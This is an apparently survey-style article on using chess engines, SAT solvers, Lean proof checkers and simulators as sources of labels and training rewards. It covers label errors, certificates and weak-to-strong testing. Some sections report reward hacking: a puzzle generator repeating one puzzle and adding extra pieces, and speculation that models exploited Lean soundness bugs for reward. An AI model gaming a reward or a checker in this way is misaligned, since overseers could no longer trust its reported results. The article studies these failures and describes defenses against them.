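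The disputed labels had little effect on training. Replacing the teacher's moves with the dataset's answers lowered the 14B student's accuracy from 44.1% to 43.6%. The 1.7B, 4B and 8B students lost 0.6, 0.1 and 1.8 points. Half a point could easily be chance, especially because each model's reported accuracy is the best of several settings for generating its moves. The drop in all four students is mild evidence that the teacher's alternatives were at least as useful for training as the listed moves, but it doesn't show that the listed moves were wrong.

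### Oracles as training rewards

Label errors do limited damage when the oracle is used only for scoring. The researcher chooses the test items, and if 1% of them are mislabeled, a score can shift by at most one percentage point. Using the oracle as a reward is riskier because training reinforces whatever gets a high score, including wrong answers that the oracle accepts.

Suppose an engine badly overrates one in every 1,000 positions. A random test of 1,000 positions will include about one such error. A program that generates 5,000 positions and keeps the one with the highest score has a 99.3% chance of generating at least one overrated position, and will probably keep it. The second procedure therefore selects for the engine's errors. Reinforcement learning repeats this selection and adjusts the model each time, so overrated positions, though rare at first, can become the model's normal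 output.

Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, ran into a related problem at Google DeepMind. They trained a model on Lichess puzzles to compose new ones, then rewarded it according to engine searches:

- A puzzle earned 1 point if its best move was clearly better than the second best and if the solution was counterintuitive, which they judged mainly by how deep Stockfish had to search to find it.
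- Any other legal position earned 0 points.
- An illegal position cost 2 points.

With this reward alone, the model soon began repeating one high-scoring puzzle. It also learned to raise its reward by adding pieces, such as a second white queen or a third black knight. Feng and colleagues then rewarded only puzzles that differed enough from earlier ones and gave no reward for boards with more pieces of a kind than a game starts with. They also penalized the model for moving too far from what it had learned from Lichess. The share of its positions that qualified as counterintuitive puzzles rose from 0.22% to 2.5%, slightly above the 2.1% in the Lichess data.

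The engine may have scored all those strange positions correctly. The reward failed because it left out variety and realism. But optimizing for the reward would also find positions that the engine misjudges, especially since this reward favors positions where a shallow search gives the wrong answer. In some of those, a deeper search than the one used for the reward might change the answer again.

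A model can learn an oracle's errors even when it doesn't control the positions. If it trains on a fixed set of puzzles with an engine's score as the reward, it gets points for repeating the engine's mistakes. If the same engine then scores the test, those mistakes count as successes again. A researcher who must use an oracle as the reward should therefore evaluate the model with something else. Feng and colleagues, for example, asked human chess experts, who rated the generated puzzles as more creative and enjoyable than puzzles composed for books.

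### Defenses

A researcher can estimate the label error rate by relabeling a random sample of test items with a much larger search budget. If none of 300 labels changes, the rate of errors that the larger search can detect is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. The sample should include a larger share of hard items than the test set does, and the researcher should estimate the error rate separately for each level of difficulty. The researcher can also use the sample to measure how often each model agrees with the wrong labels, which is $r$ in the formula above. A larger search by the same engine misses errors that don't depend on search depth, so the estimate is a lower limit on the true error rate.

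Lichess replaced its whole puzzle collection after users complained about the old puzzles. It generated the new ones with about 16 times the previous search limit so that each would have one clear solution. Users can vote puzzles up or down, and the download includes the resulting score. A low score might point to a faulty solution, though people also vote against puzzles they find dull.

Researchers can use solved positions to check the engine without relying on its own judgment. They run it on tablebase positions with the exact settings used for the labels and count the moves that turn a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The error rate in these small endings may not hold for middlegames, but a high rate is a clear warning. Adding known fortresses helps because they reveal errors that a larger search may not fix.

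Reporting results with and without disputed items shows how much the results depend on them. An item may be disputed because a larger search changed its label, another engine disagreed, or two answers had nearly equal scores. The researcher has to fix the rule for which items count as disputed before looking at the method's answers, or the choice of items could favor the method. In the earlier example with systematic errors, removing half of the wrongly labeled items would raise measured PGR from 0.44 to 0.47, and removing all of them would raise it to 0.5. It would not reach the true 0.58, because that figure includes the items on which the ceiling model had learned to be wrong. Removing disputed items therefore reduces label errors, but it also changes the test slightly and usually makes it easier.

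Accepting all equally good answers keeps a correct move from losing points just because it isn't the listed one. Grading mates in one doesn't require an engine, since a program that knows the rules can check whether a move gives checkmate.

Other moves require a definition of "equally good". *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026), a study of language models trained on chess, accepts the Lichess solution or any move that improves Stockfish's evaluation of the position. In a mate-in-three puzzle, an alternative must leave a mate in two. This rule is sound for mates because it excludes slower wins, but it works less well for other positions. With perfect evaluation, the best move preserves a position's value and no move can raise it, so an improved score shows only that the engine's estimate has changed. Comparing the alternative with the listed move avoids this problem, provided both get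 the same search budget and the tolerance is fixed in advance.

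## SAT solvers and certificates that anyone can check

SAT solvers can attach a certificate to every answer, so a researcher can check the label without trusting the solver. With a chess engine, anyone who knows the rules can confirm a checkmate, but for most other labels a researcher has to rely on the engine's track record.

A SAT solver looks for an assignment of true or false to each variable that satisfies a formula, usually a list of *clauses*. Each clause requires at least one of several conditions to hold. For example, "a or not b" requires a to be true or b to be false. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ assignments, so trying them all becomes impractical beyond a few dozen variables.

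A satisfying assignment is its own certificate, since anyone can plug it into the formula, but an "unsatisfiable" answer is harder to check because it comes with no assignment. The training labels for NeuroSAT included many such answers from the solver MiniSat.

### Proving that no solution exists

These four clauses have no solution:

1. a or b
2. not a or b
3. a or not b
4. not a or not b

A proof derives new clauses from the old ones until it reaches a contradiction:

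- **b** follows from clauses 1 and 2. If b were false, clause 1 would require a to be true and clause 2 would require it to be false.
- **not b** follows from clauses 3 and 4. If b were true, clause 3 would require a to be true and clause 4 would require it to be false.
- b can't be both true and false, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

Most solvers find such clauses as they work, using a method called *conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL). They guess values for some variables, follow the consequences until a clause fails, and then add a clause that rules out the combination of guesses responsible. In the example, a solver that guesses b is false reaches a contradiction and learns the clause b. To produce a proof, a solver mainly has to write down the clauses it learns.

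The standard format for such logs is DRAT. A DRAT file lists the learned clauses in order and ends with the *empty clause*, which no assignment can satisfy. To check a clause, the checker assumes it is false and follows the consequences to a contradiction, as in the example. The file also marks clauses that the checker can delete to save memory. Some steps add clauses, such as those defining a new variable, that don't follow from the formula but can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

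A DRAT checker has to search for the clauses that produce each contradiction. LRAT, a later format, lists them, so the entry for b in the example would point to clauses 1 and 2. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) refutes an equivalent set of clauses in two steps. Once the checker has b, clause 3 forces a to be true and clause 4 fails, so the proof doesn't need a separate entry for "not b".

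Because an LRAT checker does no searching, it can be small enough for programmers to prove that it never accepts an unsatisfiability proof for a satisfiable formula. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) points out that a verified checker at the end of the chain makes the result reliable even if the solver, or a tool between the solver and the checker, has a flaw.

### What the proofs cost

In the best-known extreme case, from 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to determine whether the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ can be colored red and blue so that no $a$, $b$ and $c$ with $a^2+b^2=c^2$ all have the same color. This is possible up to $n = 7{,}824$ and impossible from 7,825 on. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores, and the proof of impossibility filled almost 200 terabytes. The researchers also made a 68-gigabyte compressed version from which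 others can rebuild the proof. The full proof is too long for a person to read, but a checking program only has to confirm one step at a time.

Ordinary proofs are much smaller. The largest that Philipp used to test his checkers was 4.6 gigabytes. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking a proof takes roughly as long as solving the formula, but much less time with LRAT. Using a verified checker doesn't have to be slower. On a single processor thread, Philipp's verified LRAT checker was as fast as the fastest unverified one.

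Proofs take more time when the solver has to find the best solution and not just any solution. In MaxSAT, the solver tries to satisfy as many clauses as possible, and the certificate also has to show that no better solution exists. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving* (2025) reports that writing the proof added 19% to the solving time of the median problem, but that a tenth of the problems took more than 4.6 times as long. For problems with several goals at once, *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (2025) reports that writing proofs added 14% to 29% to solving time on average, depending on the algorithm. Checking those proofs took roughly 10 to 30 times as long as solving.

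### Rules that require proofs

The annual SAT Competition made proofs a normal part of solver development. According to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020), its tracks for unsatisfiable formulas have required them since 2013, and the 2020 rules required them from everyone in the Main track. (*Apply All, Prove Once* dates the Main-track requirement to 2016.)

SAT Competition's current *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* require an assignment for every satisfiable formula in all tracks and proofs of unsatisfiability in the Main track. One wrong answer or certificate disqualifies a solver. In 2025, solvers had 5,000 seconds per formula and checkers had 45,000. If the checker ran out of time, the formula counted as unsolved.

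Heule, Iser and colleagues (2024) reported no wrong certificates in that year's competition, although 19 proof checks ran out of time. A researcher who removes test items that lack a checked proof will therefore tend to lose hard ones, which makes the test easier.

The most powerful solvers don't have to provide proofs. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), by the German research group SAtRes, reports the latest competition results. The winner of the Main track solved 276 formulas with up to 5,000 seconds for each. The group's own solver, running on 800 processor cores in a different track, solved 301 with a limit of 200 seconds. The group also entered a version that checked its proofs as it ran, which did significantly worse, perhaps partly because it used a different underlying solver. A researcher may therefore have to choose between labeling more of the hardest formulas and having proofs for the labels.

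Other competitions accept more answers without proof. The PB Competition covers constraints that give variables numerical weights. The organizers check every claimed solution, but PB Competition's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), the results page for one category, warns that "An UNSATISFIABLE answer is not reliable". They check such an answer only by seeing whether any other solver found a solution.

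### Solvers that gave wrong answers

Most of the recent evidence of errors concerns SMT solvers, which extend SAT to arithmetic, sets and other mathematics. Philipp found that z3, a widely used SMT solver, wrongly reported that a simple problem about a set $B$ had no solution. The problem required $B$ to contain 0, have no members other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and have four members after being combined with itself. The set $\{0,1,2,3\}$ meets all three conditions.

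He found a similar error in clasp, which solves problems stated as logical rules. It reported "unsatisfiable" for a program with two solutions, and the same defect made it call a solution optimal when a better one existed. He reported the errors in November 2026, and within three days the solvers' developers had fixed the one in clasp and two of the three in z3.

Researchers also search for errors by *fuzzing*, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (Maltsis and Winterer, 2026) reported 135 bugs after six months of fuzzing 27 programs, including the SMT solvers z3 and cvc5. Many such bugs only make a program crash. *Once4All* (2025) separates out the bugs that affect correctness in the same two solvers, listing four that produced wrong verdicts and six that produced invalid solutions. Three of the z3 bugs in that study had been there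 for more than six years. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that fuzzing has also exposed wrong verdicts from commercial tools that engineers use to approve chip designs.

These counts aren't error rates, because fuzzing deliberately targets unusual inputs. They are also weak evidence about plain SAT solvers, which are simpler and have had to provide proofs for years.

Checking a proposed solution immediately shows whether it is valid. If a researcher checks the solutions but not the proofs of unsatisfiability, the only remaining label errors are satisfiable formulas labeled "unsatisfiable". These errors are systematic, and a model could learn to reproduce them if they cluster in one type of formula.

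Certificates also make it possible to grade a student correctly when it outperforms the oracle. A chess model graded against an engine loses a point when it finds a better move than the engine did. But a model that finds a satisfying assignment for a formula gets the point even if the solver ran out of time or wrongly called the formula unsatisfiable, because the grader can check the assignment against the formula without the solver's answer.

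### What a certificate leaves uncovered

Checkers can have bugs too. Philipp found that lrat-check, part of a widely used set of tools, accepted a "proof" that contained only the empty clause, with no justification. It therefore certified that "a or b" and "not a or b" have no solution, although setting b to true satisfies both. Another checker, drat-trim, read numbers with a leading zero in base 8, so it took "010" to mean variable 8 instead of variable 10 and found a contradiction that didn't exist.

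Verified checkers rejected these false proofs, but verification covers only what the programmers set out to prove. AI agents wrote the code and proofs for an early version of Philipp's own checker, and the proof of correctness covered the checking but not the printing of the result. Mutation testing, which plants small errors in a program, exposed the gap when a version with two commands swapped still passed verification but printed "verified" for every proof it rejected.

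A valid proof can also be about the wrong problem. The SMT solver Sundance ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions. When the only contradiction was among withdrawn assumptions, it reported "unsatisfiable" and produced a proof that a verified checker accepted. The same can happen when a researcher makes a mistake translating a puzzle into a formula. If the formula is satisfiable, the researcher can translate the solution back and test whether it solves the puzzle. This check is impossible if the mistake excluded every solution, because the solver then has no solution to return.

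Some proofs include steps that the checker accepts without verifying them. *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) describes a search that adds clauses to rule out cases it has already covered. Those clauses don't follow from the formula, so the proof marks them as trusted additions. Anyone relying on such a proof also has to trust the program that added the clauses.

### Which questions have short certificates

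A certificate is *short* if its length and checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The class *NP* consists of the yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates. "Is this formula satisfiable?" is in NP because a satisfying assignment proves a "yes". *Co-NP* consists of the questions whose "no" answers have short certificates, such as "Is this formula unsatisfiable?"

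Some questions belong to both classes, such as whether a maze has a route of at most 50 steps. A route that short proves "yes". To prove "no", one can write a number on each open square, starting with 0 at the entrance, so that the numbers on neighboring squares never differ by more than 1. If the goal's number is 51, every route takes at least 51 steps.

Nobody knows whether every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof. Most researchers doubt it, but proving that some formulas have no short proof, whatever rules of proof are used, would settle the P versus NP problem. It would show that some problems whose answers are easy to check can't be solved quickly.

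The length of the shortest proof depends on which steps are allowed. A standard example is a formula claiming that $n+1$ pigeons can fit into $n$ holes with no two sharing a hole. If each step may only combine two existing clauses, the length of the shortest refutation grows exponentially with $n$. DRAT allows short refutations because a proof can define new variables. The coloring problem may therefore have a shorter proof than the 200-terabyte one.

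### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted a hypothesis about how long SAT takes to solve, and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* concerns 3-SAT, in which each clause has three conditions. It held that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest formulas with $n$ variables. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, OpenAI's algorithm takes

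$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps. The fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows, so no constant $c$ works for all sizes. But it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 at 65,536 variables and still one half at $2^{256}$, a number with 78 digits.

Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, such as finding the largest group of people in a network who all know each other. Those arguments have lost their support, but Fortnow notes that their conclusions may still be true. The algorithm doesn't improve on existing methods for some well-known problems, including finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

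In practice, solvers will stay as they are. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the published algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat CDCL.

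Checkers also handle certificates as before, since following the steps of a proof never depended on the hypothesis. In theory, the result limits how long the certificates need to be. A complete record of the algorithm's run proves its answer, so every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula has a certificate of subexponential length. That is still long, and for formulas of any practical size it would be a record of an exhaustive search.

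### Certificates in games

A forced checkmate in chess has a certificate that anyone who knows the rules can check. For a mate in two, it consists of White's first move and a mating answer to each of Black's legal replies. If Black always has 30 replies, that makes 30 lines, and a mate in five would have $30^4$, or 810,000. The actual number is often far smaller because checks leave the defender few legal replies.

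The claim that a quiet move is best has no comparable certificate. Proving it would require showing the result of perfect play after that move and after its alternatives, and most of those lines run to the end of the game. An engine stops much earlier and estimates who is winning, so it can misjudge a fortress. A program can verify a tablebase by comparing each position's entry with the entries one move later, but the complete tables for just seven pieces take up terabytes.

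Complexity theorists have proved that in chess generalized to boards of any size, the time needed to determine who wins grows exponentially with the size of the board, if the rules don't limit the length of the game. If wins in this game always had short certificates, so would the answers to every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle in exponential time. Few researchers believe that, although nobody has ruled it out. These results don't strictly apply to ordinary chess, because its board is fixed, but they make it unlikely that a general method for producing short certificates exists.

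### Debate as a shorter check

A debate can replace a huge certificate with a single line of play. Suppose one debater claims a mate in five and chooses White's moves, while the other chooses Black's. The judge sees nine moves instead of 810,000 lines and only has to know the rules. The first debater can force mate within those moves if the claim is true, and otherwise the second can prevent it.

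The same scheme works for other questions in which two sides alternate claims and objections for several rounds. If the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, the scheme covers every problem in *PSPACE*, the class that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way. PSPACE contains both NP and co-NP, which is why early proponents of AI debate hoped that a judge with little computing power could supervise a much more powerful system.

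Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that this guarantee assumes the debaters already know the winning arguments. In training, debaters have to learn those arguments from the judge's verdicts, without seeing the correct answers. Lechner and colleagues constructed cases in which opposing debaters never learn the correct answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

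They also studied a judge who is sometimes wrong. For every $d > 1$, they found problems that a learner can master with at most $d$ mistakes if the judge is reliable. If $k$ verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes on these problems grows at least in proportion to $d \times k$. With ordinary labels, the best learners make about $k$ mistakes plus an amount that grows more slowly than $k$. A small share of wrong verdicts can therefore do much more harm in a debate than the same share of wrong labels. They showed this only for some problems, and typical ones may behave differently.

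Lechner and colleagues expect future AI systems to outperform people largely through knowledge about the world that people lack, rather than mainly by solving the hardest problems in NP or PSPACE. They cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a system that probably succeeds by learning regularities in nature. To confirm such a regularity, someone has to compare it with observations, whereas a judge can confirm a checkmate from the rules of chess alone.

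## Proof checkers as a source of labels

A SAT certificate covers only formulas built from true-or-false variables. A proof checker can check a proof of almost any mathematical claim, once someone has written the claim and its proof in a formal language. Much of the recent AI work uses Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and Mathlib, a Lean library of mathematics that human experts review.

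Getting a label from Lean takes three steps:

1. A person or a program writes the claim in Lean, using definitions from Mathlib or new ones.
2. A prover, which can be a mathematician, a search program or a language model, writes a proof. The prover can use short commands that Lean expands into elementary steps.
3. The *kernel*, a small core program, checks every elementary step against fixed rules and accepts or rejects the proof.

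As with a SAT certificate, the origin of the proof makes no difference.

### One-sided labels

If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and its label is "true". If the kernel rejects the proof, that proof is faulty, but the statement may still be true. The statement may also be true if the prover runs out of time. To label it "false", the prover has to prove its negation. Some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof from Lean's axioms, such as the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets.

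Suppose 500 of 1,000 hard statements are true, and a prover finds proofs of 100 of them. A researcher who labels the rest "false" gets 900 such labels, and 400 of them (44%) are wrong. The errors are systematic because they all fall on true statements that are hard to prove. If the prover also tries the negations and disproves 150 statements, the researcher has 250 correct labels and 750 unlabeled statements. The test then covers only statements the prover can settle, so it loses hard items, much as a test built from SAT problems does when proof checks time out.

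Trying to prove a statement's negation also exposes faulty test items. The AI system in *Maestro* (2026) disproved 22 statements that benchmarks had presented as theorems to prove. Eleven came from NTP4VC, a benchmark of software verification problems, six from FATE-X, and five from three other benchmarks. Most had been mistranslated into Lean, but in one case the source paper itself was wrong.

One of the 22 was a Putnam competition problem about a power series $f$ whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. Given that $f(2/3) = 3/2$, the task is to prove that $f(1/2)$ is irrational. The benchmark's formal statement used `f 1/2`, which Lean parses as $f(1)/2$. Infinitely many of the coefficients must be 1, so the sum for $f(1)$ diverges, and Lean assigns divergent sums the value 0. The formal statement is therefore equivalent to the false claim that 0 is irrational.

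### Errors in the formal statement

A statement can be wrong and still compile. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$, $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so $a = b = c = 0$ is a counterexample. Lean still compiles the statement, although a sound kernel would reject any attempted proof of it.

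An error that makes a benchmark statement false lowers every prover's score, and one that makes it too easy inflates scores. A theorem about whole numbers that are both below 3 and above 5 is true whatever its conclusion, because there are no such numbers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of five Lean benchmarks, found contradictory assumptions of this kind. It also found several problems in two of the benchmarks, FormalMath and ProverBench, whose meaning changed because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Trying to prove the negation won't catch a theorem with contradictory assumptions, since the theorem is true, but a researcher can ask the prover to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone.

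A formal problem can also be easier than the original. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports that some formal statements in miniF2F, a set of competition problems, contained the solution, so the prover only had to verify an answer that human contestants had to find. One of the corrected versions removes the solution, so the prover has to supply it.

Sometimes the mistake comes from the mathematical literature. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark that includes open problems, separates translation errors from two other kinds that even a perfect translation would preserve: statements that changed as people copied them from paper to paper, and source texts that were wrong to begin with.

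The Lean code released with a paper may also prove something other than the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports on Xena that in about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but anyone who labeled all 290 main theorems "checked in Lean" would mislabel about 13% of them.

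### Extra axioms

Lean proofs normally rest on three standard axioms, but an author can add more. A false axiom makes everything provable. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so checking for added ones is quick, but someone has to run the check.

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The “proof” uses `native_decide`, a Lean command that runs a compiled program and adds the result as an axiom, without having the kernel repeat the calculation. Lean's definition of an operation that extracts part of a text differed from its compiled code. When the starting position was extremely large, the definition gave an empty text and the compiled code gave the whole text. Together, these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any theorem follows from that contradiction. The kernel had no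 bug, and the list of axioms included the one that `native_decide` added.

### Bugs in the checker

The kernel can also have *soundness bugs*, which let it accept a proof of a false statement. Release notes by Lean (2026) from July and August 2026 describe seven. The table shows whether these bugs could also defeat two other safeguards: *Comparator*, the recommended tool for checking proofs from an untrusted source, and *nanoda*, an independent kernel written in another programming language.

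| Version | Released in 2026 | Soundness bugs first fixed | Effect on other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | July 22 | 1 | Comparator unaffected |
| 4.32.2 | July 28 | 1 | Comparator vulnerable |
| 4.33.0 | August 10 | 3 | Comparator vulnerable to one |
| 4.33.1 | August 21 | 2 | nanoda accepted a false proof based on one |

Version 4.33.1 also fixed a memory error that an attacker could have turned into a proof of a falsehood, according to Lean (2026).

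A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture revealed the July 28 bug. The conjecture is that a number always reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which he had produced with AI assistance, on July 25. Excerpts from the developers' account in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explain the bug. For certain nested definitions, the kernel generates a helper definition. If the original definition's contents did not use a parameter, the helper left it out, and the kernel never checked what the prover had supplied for it. The developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a bug report.

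A week-old copy of nanoda accepted the same false proof. It checked the spot that the official kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made it accept this particular expression. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for such definitions was a port of the official code. A second checker, like a second game engine, helps most when its developers worked independently.

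These bugs are unlikely to spoil an ordinary proof. The Collatz exploit needed a program that sent a malformed definition straight to the kernel, since Lean's usual front end would have rejected it. But models are getting good at finding such openings. An engineer found the July 22 bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's internal models found one of the August bugs, for which an agent then wrote two different exploits. (nanoda catches both.)

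In November 2026, Lean's Kernel Arena was testing 36 proof-checker entries on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official checker, version 4.35.0, classified all 247 correctly. This result is reassuring only about the kinds of error that people have thought to test for.

### Proofs too long for people to check

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles a year to repair. The proof published in 1995 is 129 pages long. Translating it into the proof checker Lean was expected to take years, because every step must be spelled out and Lean's library, Mathlib, lacked much of the theory.

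In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. Each of the errors above has a matching safeguard:

- **Wrong statement.** A comparator confirmed that the final theorem matches Mathlib's own statement of it.
- **Extra axioms.** The proof uses only the three standard ones.
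- **Kernel bugs.** nanoda checked the proof too, according to the companion document, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

Before working on an intermediate statement, the agents usually had other agents check that it was true as written, and this caught several false statements early. People occasionally set priorities but wrote no Lean beyond the one-line goal.

Even running the checker took some effort. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the result, but his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

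The classification of finite simple groups has a much longer proof. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists every finite simple group. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

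The project also found problems in the published proofs. Most were minor, such as typographical errors and missing assumptions, but 34 were noteworthy departures from the published arguments. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, found a flaw in a published argument for the theorem and used a different one. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, writes that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Labeling a theorem as true therefore doesn't establish that any particular argument for it is correct.

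The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line, so it is easier to check than the statement of the classification, which depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups that fit no general family. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of those groups carefully. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, that group would be a counterexample and the theorem would be unprovable. The proof is weaker evidence against a definition that accidentally admits extra groups, because such a definition would weaken the claim that every finite simple group is on the list, and a weaker claim is still provable.

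### Training with a proof checker

Researchers have used proof checkers mainly as a source of training rewards. *AI for Mathematics*, a digest of news from the field, describes ByteDance's BFS-Prover, which set a record on miniF2F in February 2025. Its training used *expert iteration*, in which a model attempts many problems and then trains on its successful attempts, and a second method in which the model learned preferences from Lean's compiler feedback. The model got feedback from the oracle itself on all its training problems, so this work doesn't test weak-to-strong or easy-to-hard generalization.

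Published experiments that use Lean to score either kind of generalization are hard to find, but one would be fairly simple to set up. A researcher could collect statements that have a proof or disproof accepted by Lean, train a model on those with short proofs or disproofs, and test whether it can judge the truth of those with long ones. For a weak-to-strong version, a smaller model would supply the training labels, and the researcher would use Lean's labels to compute the performance gap recovered. The model must not have access to Lean during the test. Anthropic reports that Claude already seems to use partial Lean proofs to check its own ideas.

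Using Lean as a reward brings back the problem of models learning an oracle's errors. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a wager on the forum LessWrong, a bettor named Max argues that models trained by reinforcement learning reliably learn to cheat and will do the same with Lean. He adds that some of the bugs OpenAI reported may have been found because a model was exploiting them for reward. That is speculation, but the mechanism is plausible, because a model could use one exploitable bug to earn full reward on every problem, including unsolvable ones. Rechecking a sample of accepted proofs with a kernel not used in training would catch many such cases.

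### Correct and not understood

Lean gives a valid proof of $2 + 2 = 4$ the same label as a valid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The label doesn't show whether a result is important, whether its proof contains a new idea, or whether anyone has understood it.

Mathematicians have objected to treating such labels as the goal. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. They accept that language models can now solve major open problems, but call problem-solving a tool and a proxy for the real aim, conceptual understanding (第一财经, *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, 2026). In the past, a solution to a famous problem usually came with new methods, which other mathematicians then simplified until students could learn them. The signers warn that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy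 the conditions in which new ideas develop.

Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that these objections won't hold up over time. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that standards for understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups was already more than any one mathematician could fully absorb, and interpreting an AI system's proof may likewise take many people.

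The Fermat project shows that a proof can receive a label well before it is understood. The proof relies on work by Barry Mazur, who had published more than one argument that might have worked. About five hours after the agents finished that part, a human reviewer's remark led Claude to reread the accepted statements and work out which of Mazur's arguments it had followed.

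## Numerical simulators as a source of labels

Unlike a proof checker's label, which depends only on the rules of logic, a numerical simulator's label is about the physical world, so it can be wrong even when the program does exactly what its programmers intended.

A numerical simulator can label the question of how long a dropped ball takes to reach the ground. A researcher chooses equations of motion, enters the height of the drop and divides time into short steps. The simulator computes the ball's speed and height at the end of each step from their values at its start, and the time when the height reaches zero becomes the label. For air flowing over a wing, the simulator also divides space into a grid and updates the speed and pressure at every grid point.

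Suppose a real ball falls from 20 meters and lands after 2.07 seconds, slightly slowed by the air. (Its top speed in air is 36 meters per second.) A simulation of the fall can contain three kinds of error:

- **Wrong equations.** If the equations leave out air resistance, their exact answer is 2.02 seconds.
- **Too coarse a grid.** Suppose the program solves those same equations in steps of a tenth of a second, and moves the ball through each step at the speed it had at the start. It then gets 2.07 seconds instead of 2.02.
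- **Wrong input values.** If someone enters a height of 21 meters, the exact answer without air resistance also becomes 2.07 seconds.

The last two labels happen to be correct because a second error cancels the effect of the missing air resistance. A simulator that matches one measurement may therefore still have the wrong equations.

Grid errors come partly from the spacing of the grid, but *Neural Emulator Superiority* (Koehler and Thuerey, 2025) also lists errors from the size of the time steps, from simplifying nonlinear equations, and from stopping an iterative calculation before it converges.

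### Estimating the grid error

A researcher can estimate the grid error without knowing the right answer, by running the simulation on two grids. In a *second-order* method, halving the grid spacing $h$ cuts the error to about a quarter, so the result is roughly

$$f(h) = f^* + C h^2$$

where $f^*$ is the exact solution of the equations and $C$ is an unknown constant. Suppose such a method gives 1.040 on one grid and 1.010 on a grid twice as fine. The error on the coarse grid is four times the error on the fine one, so the difference of 0.030 is three times the fine grid's error. That error is about 0.010, and the extrapolated value is

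$$f^* \approx 1.010 - \frac{1.040 - 1.010}{3} = 1.000$$

A third grid, twice as fine again, should give about 1.0025. If it gives 1.006 instead, the error isn't shrinking as assumed and the extrapolation is unreliable.

None of this tests whether the equations describe the real system. The value 1.000 estimates what the chosen equations predict. For the falling ball, smaller time steps would move the label from 2.07 seconds to 2.02, further from the truth. Rechecking a chess label with a larger search by the same engine has a similar limitation.

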